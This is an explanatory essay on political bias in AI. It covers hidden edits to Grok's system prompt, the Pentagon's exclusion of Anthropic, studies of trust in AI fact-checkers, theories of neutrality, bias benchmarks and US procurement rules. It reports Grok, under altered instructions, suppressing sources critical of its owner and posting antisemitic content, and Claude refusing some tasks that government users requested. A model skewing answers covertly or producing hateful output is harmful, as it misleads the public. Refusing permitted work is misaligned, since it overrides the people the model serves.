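In 2025 Elon Musk owned both xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and the social network X, where users often ask Grok in public whether someone else's post is true. Since Musk controlled both the developer and the deployer, critics didn't have to decide which to blame.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that read "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to Latin Times, it was in the part of the prompt about search results. Under this instruction, Grok had to leave out certain evidence but did not have to praise either man. If ten articles discussed who spreads misinformation and six named Musk, Grok would have to answer from the other four.

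Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that Musk had not been involved, and xAI reversed the change. Outsiders couldn't check this account. If it is accurate, a single employee was able to change what Grok told everyone on X about its owner and the president.

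On 14 May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had made similar allegations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). xAI did not publish the wording or name the person responsible. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but language models often invent such details.

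Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* connected this episode to the one in February. It noted that people had long wondered whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with Grok for political reasons, but also that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. Such contradictions don't rule out meddling, because someone who edits the prompt can override Grok's usual answers on a chosen topic for a few hours.

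After the May episode, xAI said employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without a review. According to IT-Online, the company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and users accused Grok of tilting to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. xAI also instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, in some cases unprompted.

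Musk and xAI gave several explanations. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the blame on users. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* says the update made Grok draw on X users' posts, including extremist ones, and told it that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A few days later, in a post reproduced by Maginative, Musk complained that the internet held a mountain of left-wing nonsense and much less from the right. That imbalance might explain why a model leans left, but it hardly explains why one would praise Hitler.

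| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Give a set response on a political topic (exact wording not published) | Don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims; don't be afraid to offend |
| Whom xAI or Musk blamed | A former OpenAI employee | Someone xAI did not name | Users' prompts, a software update and extremist posts on X |
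| Whom critics suspected | Musk | Musk or his lieutenants | Musk |
| How outsiders learned the wording | Users read the prompt | They didn't | They read part of it on GitHub, and xAI disclosed the rest |

Publishing the prompts let critics point to a sentence and demand its removal, much as Volt did with the eight-party limit on the Wahl-O-Mat. But if xAI's account of the July posts is right, the instructions that caused them came from old code that the update had put back into use. A critic who had read only the new lines on GitHub might then have blamed the wrong sentence.

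Prompts are also only part of what shapes a model. The Decoder noted that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it adjusted the model's behaviour. The newest version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or the Middle East. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself, which suggests that the behaviour came from training. So publishing the prompts exposes their author to criticism more than it exposes the people who train the model.

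### Letters from politicians

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers misleading, suggested that they might break the state's consumer-protection law, and demanded internal records. He treated the ranking as a factual question and pointed to Trump's record of support for Israel. But the ranking was a contested judgment, because it depends on how much weight one gives to presidents' policy towards Israel, their remarks about Jews and their dealings with extremists.

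Members of Congress sent similar letters, mostly choosing their targets along party lines. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, not including xAI, for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to censor AI. In September, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's decision to give xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, so her accusation covered the deployer as well as the developer. There were exceptions, such as a letter to Musk from House members of both parties about Grok's antisemitic posts.

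In October 2025, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn accused Google of bias against conservatives after its Gemma model produced a fabricated allegation of sexual misconduct against her. The allegation was false by anybody's standard. To show that Gemma was also biased, someone would have to ask it the same question about many politicians and find that it produces more false allegations about conservatives than about liberals.

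Such letters can take up a company's time and add to its legal fees, and the federal government can also stop buying its product. In July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required language models bought by federal agencies to be politically neutral. Seven months later, he told every agency to stop using one company's models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a model developed by Anthropic, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two,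 on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 27 February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

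Both men objected that a private company could limit what the military did with its model, not that Claude gave left-wing answers. They thought such decisions belonged to the president and his appointees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed the day before that the department makes military decisions, and had offered to help it move to another supplier. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

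Anthropic could influence how the military used Claude through the contract and through training. It had no technical means of enforcing the contract's terms, and it couldn't see what the department did with the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom, and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons.

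The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, gave a lot of weight to Claude's training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September, two of three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it doesn't want the model to perform, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

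The majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation. In the majority's view, the president and the secretary had to decide how to balance the competing risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Under this ruling, a developer's control over a model's design counts as power over the people who later use it, which is part of the relocation claim. But every developer has this power. A model from xAI or OpenAI also reflects choices its developer made in training, so the department would have to trust that developer too.

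Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had ruled the other way on 27 August. She was reviewing a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was "trust", which the department said it had lost partly because of Anthropic's statements to the press.

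Lin describes Anthropic's influence as much more limited than Katsas does. Once the department has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. Each new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud suppliers test it first. The government had also emphasized some refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked with the government to solve the problem. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

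She also doubted that the department really feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk, emailed Amodei two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal.

Some of the disagreement between the courts comes from the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" its design. An American company that openly declares its restrictions fits the second description more easily than the first. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

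The courts also gave different weight to what a developer can do before it delivers a model. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, Claude will still refuse them after delivery, even if the company can no longer change the software. The department can test for these refusals, as Lin stressed, but testers can try only some of the situations that soldiers will face, and they could miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual one. Any military that buys a model it did not train has this problem, so it doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

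Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defends the designation on practical grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a supplier makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Anthropic's lawyer answered this kind of argument at the May hearing by saying that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier. The dispute is therefore about the penalty, which can also cost Anthropic its business with military contractors.

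Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company warned that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases.

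### Anger at algorithms and anger at people

Laboratory evidence suggests that ordinary people react more mildly to a machine's unfairness than these politicians did. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published as *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. Participants read about a company that had discriminated against women, and some were told that an algorithm had made the decisions, others that a person had. Those told it was an algorithm were less outraged and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

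The reason seems to be that participants were less likely to think an algorithm was prejudiced, and it is hard to be angry at something that bears no ill will. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when their employees did.

Christina Pan and colleagues studied whether people accept moderation decisions as legitimate. They showed American Facebook users a series of decisions and varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. If a platform replaces its contractors with a model that makes the same decisions, it should therefore expect most of the people who disliked those decisions to keep disliking them.

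*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two AI fact-checking chatbots with open political leanings, both built on the same OpenAI model. One could search only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Both also had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. The 705 American participants rated how far they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again.

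In the first study, 412 people used one chatbot for four headlines and the other chatbot for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose a chatbot and kept it. The average changes in trust were large for a five-point scale:

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
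| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference. In the first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot did, but the effect size was 0.11 on a measure where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. He and colleagues found a clearer difference for true headlines that were bad for the participant's own side. Trust in those headlines rose less among participants who saw the chatbot as politically distant.

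When people could choose a chatbot, however, they cared about its politics. In the second study, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-wing chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-wing one. Partisans may thus prefer a chatbot that leans their way but still believe one that leans the other way when they have no choice.

Neither study included a human fact-checker, so they can't show whether partisans trust AI more than people. He and colleagues cite two earlier findings that are more relevant. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023) found that merely labelling a source as AI can make it seem less partisan. Horne (2025) found that, among people with little trust in news organisations, AI warning labels reduced trust in headlines more than labels from other sources did. Those are the people most likely to have accused human fact-checkers of bias, so automation might win over some of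 the harshest critics. But it could do so even if the AI deserved no more trust than the people it replaced. In He and colleagues' experiments, a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it.

Outside the laboratory, users also seem to choose which chatbot judges for them. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes Renault and colleagues' study of requests on X between February and September 2025, a period that includes most of Grok's troubles that year. People asked Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check facts 1,555,275 times in English. Those who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. Some people tagged the chatbot only to mock the post's author.

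Renault and colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). These figures show that checking a political post involves a good deal of judgment, for professionals as well as for Grok. Grok's answers could still have a political slant, because two judges can disagree with their colleagues equally often and lean in opposite directions.

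### Fewer complaints, fewer targets

These experiments may be consistent with the public disputes. Suppose 100 local editors each make 1,000 decisions a year, and one decision in 100 makes somebody angry enough to complain, so each editor gets ten complaints. If one company's model takes over all the decisions and people are half as likely to get angry, complaints fall from 1,000 to 500, but all 500 are about the same company. A senator would probably be more likely to write to that company about 500 complaints than to an editor about ten.

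If Bigman and colleagues are right that people react more mildly to algorithms because they see no motive, people should be less forgiving once somebody shows them one. In February 2025, Grok's critics had a written instruction that protected its owner, Elon Musk, and they blamed him at once. The Dutch data protection authority had no such evidence about the chatbots' voting advice, and it accused nobody of deliberately biasing it. This contrast fits the explanation, though the two cases differ in many other ways, including how people already felt about Musk.

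The experiments leave out much of what happens in politics. Their participants mostly judged decisions that did not affect them, and no president told them whom to blame. The study by He and colleagues measured trust in headlines, which is different from believing that a fact-checker is fair. A participant could accept every verdict and still support a politician who wanted to investigate the chatbot's developer.

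The public cases have the opposite weakness. They became well known because something went badly wrong or a powerful person was angry, so they are not a random sample of automated judgments. Musk is also an unusual owner, with strong public opinions and a platform on which everyone can see his chatbot's mistakes. A less visible company such as JPMorgan may use software to make thousands of contested judgments a year and never face an accusation. For better evidence, a researcher could randomly sample a few thousand of the requests that Renault and colleagues collected, count how many answers led somebody to allege bias, and record whether they blamed Grok, xAI or Musk.

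## Can a model be politically neutral?

Whether an accusation of bias is fair depends on what counts as an unbiased answer, and people use at least three different standards for that. No model can meet all three on every question. But testers who choose one standard and state it can show that some models treat two political sides much more equally than other models do. The question now has practical consequences in the United States, where a presidential order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

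### Aim, procedure and effect

A system is neutral in aim if nobody designed it to help one side. It is neutral in procedure if it applies the same rule to everyone, and neutral in effect if it leaves neither side better placed than the other.

Suppose a city council asks a model to read 1,000 public comments on rent control and quote the ten that cite the most evidence. Nobody on the council wants to favour either side, and the model applies the same rule to every comment. The landlords' association employs people who cite studies, while most tenants write about their own rent, so eight of the ten quotations come from landlords. The summary helps the landlords even though its aim and procedure are neutral.

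The council could reserve five places for tenants, but it would then be deliberately applying different standards to the two groups. The effect might still not count as neutral, because tenants could reasonably ask for seven places if they wrote 700 of the comments.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote the political philosopher John Rawls, who described a neutral state as one that does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view of the good life over another. They point out that this neutrality of aim is hard to judge because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions, and that neutrality of effect is not much easier to judge because consequences are so uncertain. Neutrality of procedure is easier to test, since one can give a model two similar requests and compare the answers.

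### When to state something as a fact

A model that never gives an opinion still has to decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough to state it without hedging. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values always enter this decision. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call his reasoning the argument from inductive risk.

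As in the lobbying vote, the threshold depends on how bad someone thinks each kind of error is. If the evidence makes it 85 percent likely that a pesticide harms farm workers' children, someone who thinks a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed warning wouldn't want the model to call the pesticide harmful, but someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would. A farmers' lobby and a union could therefore accept the same studies and still disagree about whether the model's answer was biased.

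Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. A model could likewise output a probability, such as "about 85 percent". Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports 85 percent has already accepted that the probability is 85 percent.

Heather Douglas developed that objection in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using the example of a study of the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous, and a reader who sees only the final probability can't tell how those slides were counted.

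Gregor Betz has defended the ideal of value-free science by arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until hardly anyone would dispute them, for example by giving a range of 70 to 95 percent. Hedging leaves less room for value judgments. This approach suits a model that can write a paragraph, but not one that has to vote "For" or "Against" or decide whether a post stays up.

The values involved also don't have to be partisan. A model that applies a 90 percent certainty threshold to every claim will annoy the left on some questions and the right on others. It would be partisan if the threshold were 95 percent for claims that help one party and 70 percent for claims that help the other, and a tester could check for that difference.

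### Why neutrality might be impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that a model takes some position whatever it does. Moderate views are a political position, silence favours whichever side is already stronger, and the idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. They add that the people who choose a model's training data and rate its answers may pass on their own biases. Because models generate text partly at random, one that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

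These arguments work best against neutrality of effect. If silence helps the stronger side, a model that says nothing affects the outcome, though it may be treating both sides by the same rule. The point about moderates is an objection to a model that always recommends a compromise, but not to one that describes both positions well. The technical arguments show that neutrality is difficult, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance.

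They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and suggest eight ways to approximate it.

| Applies to | Approximation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse | Withholds useful information, such as what a minority's rights are |
| One answer | Give a related fact instead | The fact can look like an endorsement |
| One answer | Present all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
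| One answer | Take a side but label it | The answer can still do harm |
| One system | Treat all users and parties alike | Rules out personal advice |
| One system | Match each user's politics | Reinforces what the user already believes |
| One system | Publish the system's leanings | Can influence even users who know about them |
| All systems | Have many systems with different leanings | Users may get confusing or unsafe answers |

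Fisher and colleagues then examined which approach four then-current models took. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21 percent of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in about 8 percent. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, and in a small check its classifications matched those of human readers only 75 percent of the time.

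The researchers had to decide which questions called for neutrality, and they wanted direct answers about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69 percent of the questions about these rights, and the researchers called it the most cautious of the four models. A government that rejects one of those rights might call the same answers fair.

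### What the tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. Fortune linked Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", but eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the company had been training Claude to describe opposing views fairly since early 2024.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a heated liberal question to a heated conservative one. GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

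- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored no worse than 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

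OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Like Meta's rate of wrongful removals, this figure is a share of a very large total. If one response in 100 concerned politics, nearly 1 percent of political responses could be biased.

Heated liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than heated conservative ones did. The models may lean left, or the testers may have written angrier liberal questions. One liberal question about immigration mentions "racist border militarization" and dying children, and its conservative counterpart describes the country as "being invaded". People will disagree about which is more extreme.

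Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of opposing requests, such as one to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care and one to argue that the law weakens it. A pair passes if the model helps equally well with both. In 2025, two Claude models scored 94 and 95 percent, GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Llama 4 scored 66 percent, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. A model that refused every request would treat both sides identically, so Anthropic also measures refusals, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports. Anthropic acknowledged that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it.

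Claude graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded the answers to 250 of the prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such a pair as equal treatment.

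The tester also decides which requests to pair. Essays for and against a health-care law make a reasonable pair, but essays arguing that vaccines do and don't cause autism make one only if the tester thinks a model should help equally with true and false claims.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest models had scored 99 percent for even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, could not determine how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or what had graded them. The site ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the Claude models, with a judge from another developer, and the models passed 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true pass rate from about 82 to 98 percent.

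*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, tests how models answer political questions when nobody has asked them to take a side. About 10,000 Americans judged answers by 24 models to 30 questions. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant.

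*The Washington Post* based its own test on that study's questions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Even Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of American coverage, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left's arguments in 43 percent of answers, both sides' in 47 percent, and only the right's in none.

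| Test | What the model receives | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The same topic in five political tones | None of five listed faults |
| Anthropic | The same task for each side | Equal help for both sides |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | An open political question | Readers see no slant |
| *The Washington Post* | An open political question | Both sides' arguments appear |

Claude can score above 90 percent on Anthropic's test and below 50 percent on the *Post*'s without either test being wrong. The tests used different versions of Claude, but they also measure different things. Anthropic's measures how well the model argues for whichever side the user chooses, while the *Post*'s measures what it offers a user who hasn't chosen. An advocacy group that wants help with a leaflet should care more about Anthropic's test, and somebody who asks a chatbot what to think of a new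 law should care more about the *Post*'s.

Each test also needs a midpoint. Suppose one party wants to double the minimum wage, the other wants to leave it alone, and three-quarters of voters want a small rise. A tester who takes the midpoint from the parties would expect the model to present their two positions equally. A tester who takes it from public opinion would treat the small rise as the centre and both parties as outliers. Evidence might show how many jobs each policy would eliminate and how much it would raise pay, but not how many job losses a given rise in pay would justify.

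OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the two main American parties, so a question that both parties ignore is less likely to appear. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall relied on American readers, and readers in Sweden or Poland might have placed the political centre elsewhere. Readers can also mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one if it contradicts their beliefs.

Thilo Hagendorff objects to treating a left-wing lean as a fault. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes his argument that researchers who do so are "actively arguing against AI alignment", because they encourage developers to violate the principle that models should be helpful, honest and harmless. Honest answers can favour one side when the evidence does. But requiring models to be harmless doesn't settle political disputes, since opponents and supporters of abortion rights, for example,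 disagree about who is harmed.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It covers only models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but was obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

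The first of the order's two principles, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Rudner's problem applies here, because somebody has to decide how incomplete the information must be before the model has to acknowledge uncertainty.

The second principle, "ideological neutrality", sets one standard for models and another for developers. Models must not manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments. If a model leans left because of the text it learned from, its developer can say that nobody intended it. The gap between the two standards resembles the dispute in lending over whether discrimination includes unintended effects.

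The order makes an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, evaluations or similar documents. Disclosure is one answer to the argument from inductive risk, because a developer that can't avoid value choices can at least state them. But Fisher and colleagues note that a model's slant can influence even people who know about it.

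Supporters can point to the order's examples. One image generator had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which was inaccurate by anyone's standard. Another model had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups, which clearly violates procedural neutrality. The government is also a customer, entitled to choose what it buys. The *Post*'s results, which came a year later, suggest the concern about left-leaning answers was justified for at least some models.

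Critics can point out that DEI is the only ideology the order names, and that its description of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asked a model why lenders refuse more Black applicants, a truthful answer might have to discuss research on discrimination, and another official could call that answer ideological. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's briefing *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

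The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. They must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

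- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to send complaints

An agency can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, including system prompts, training details, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics. It should treat the requirements as material to the contract, so it can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

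The memo sets no required test or passing score. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor that chooses its own questions, midpoint and grader has considerable control over the result, even if it acts in good faith.

### From "unbiased" to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal purchases, spent most of 2026 trying to write the principles into a contract clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the first draft named DEI as a dogma and could make vendors pay for removing a model that broke the principles. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI and required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

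Vendors still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors as saying that companies that merely resell or host a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts instead.

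EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other civil liberties groups argued that the government could test models against its own benchmarks without defining "objectivity" or "ideological neutrality". They feared that an administration could then press developers to change their models to suit its politics. This objection applies whichever party is in power, so conservatives might share it under a different president.

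The GSA gave way on much of this in its final clause, in force since 19 October, which mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The contractor must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes the model's output more biased. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

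Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of the principles and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she agreed the government should test models for bias, but didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

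The Pentagon continued to use the original principles. On 20 October it sent purchasing officials templates for applying them and told them compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Each part of the department can adapt the wording to its own purchases, so two offices could hold the same model to different standards. The government's best-known action against a supposedly "woke" developer, its exclusion of Anthropic, relied on supply-chain laws, not this order.

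A contract could avoid much of the dispute over vagueness by naming a standard. An agency might require a model to give equal help on 95 percent of a published set of paired requests, as judged by a grader that neither the agency nor the vendor controls. People would still argue, but about which requests belonged in the set, and a vendor would know whether it had passed.

Some differences between models are too large for such arguments to explain. On the *Post*'s questions, Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time, and the model behind ChatGPT hardly ever did. Changing the political label on a few arguments would not close that gap. Someone who believes the evidence favours the left on most of those questions might still prefer ChatGPT's answers, but would have to defend them as accurate rather than even-handed.

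## Are value choices easier to inspect in a machine than in a person?

Value choices are usually easier to inspect in a machine than in a person, if somebody has access to the machine and its records. A tester can give a scoring program the same application twice, with one fact changed, and see whether the score moves. This test is harder to run on a loan officer, who would probably notice that the two applications were nearly identical. The advantage is largest for software that predicts one defined outcome. It is smaller for language models, because much of what shapes their answers happens in training that outsiders rarely see. Even when people outside a company can see a value choice clearly, they may have no power to change it.

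### Questions a manager can't answer

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) begin *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* with the difficulty of proving discrimination in court. A manager accused of rejecting women may lie about his reasons. He may also not know them, since psychologists have found that people often construct explanations for their choices afterwards. In one eye-tracking study, recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each CV, so a recruiter called as a witness would have little to remember.

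Statistics often can't show how an employer weighed candidates' qualifications. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might have mattered, there are too few similar candidates to compare.

Software for screening job applicants consists of two programs. The screener takes one applicant's details and returns a score. The trainer builds the screener from records of past employees. People choose the outcome the trainer should predict, the facts it may use, the past cases it learns from, and the training procedure. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener follows mechanically from these choices, so if it scores women lower than men, the cause must be one of the choices or a difference between the groups that arose elsewhere, such as in their schooling.

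An investigator can question each decision made in building hiring software. A police force that trains its software to predict how many arrests applicants will make will hire different officers from one that trains it to predict good relations with residents. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges. It could also rig the training data by hiring only its least productive minority applicants for a while and training the software on their records.

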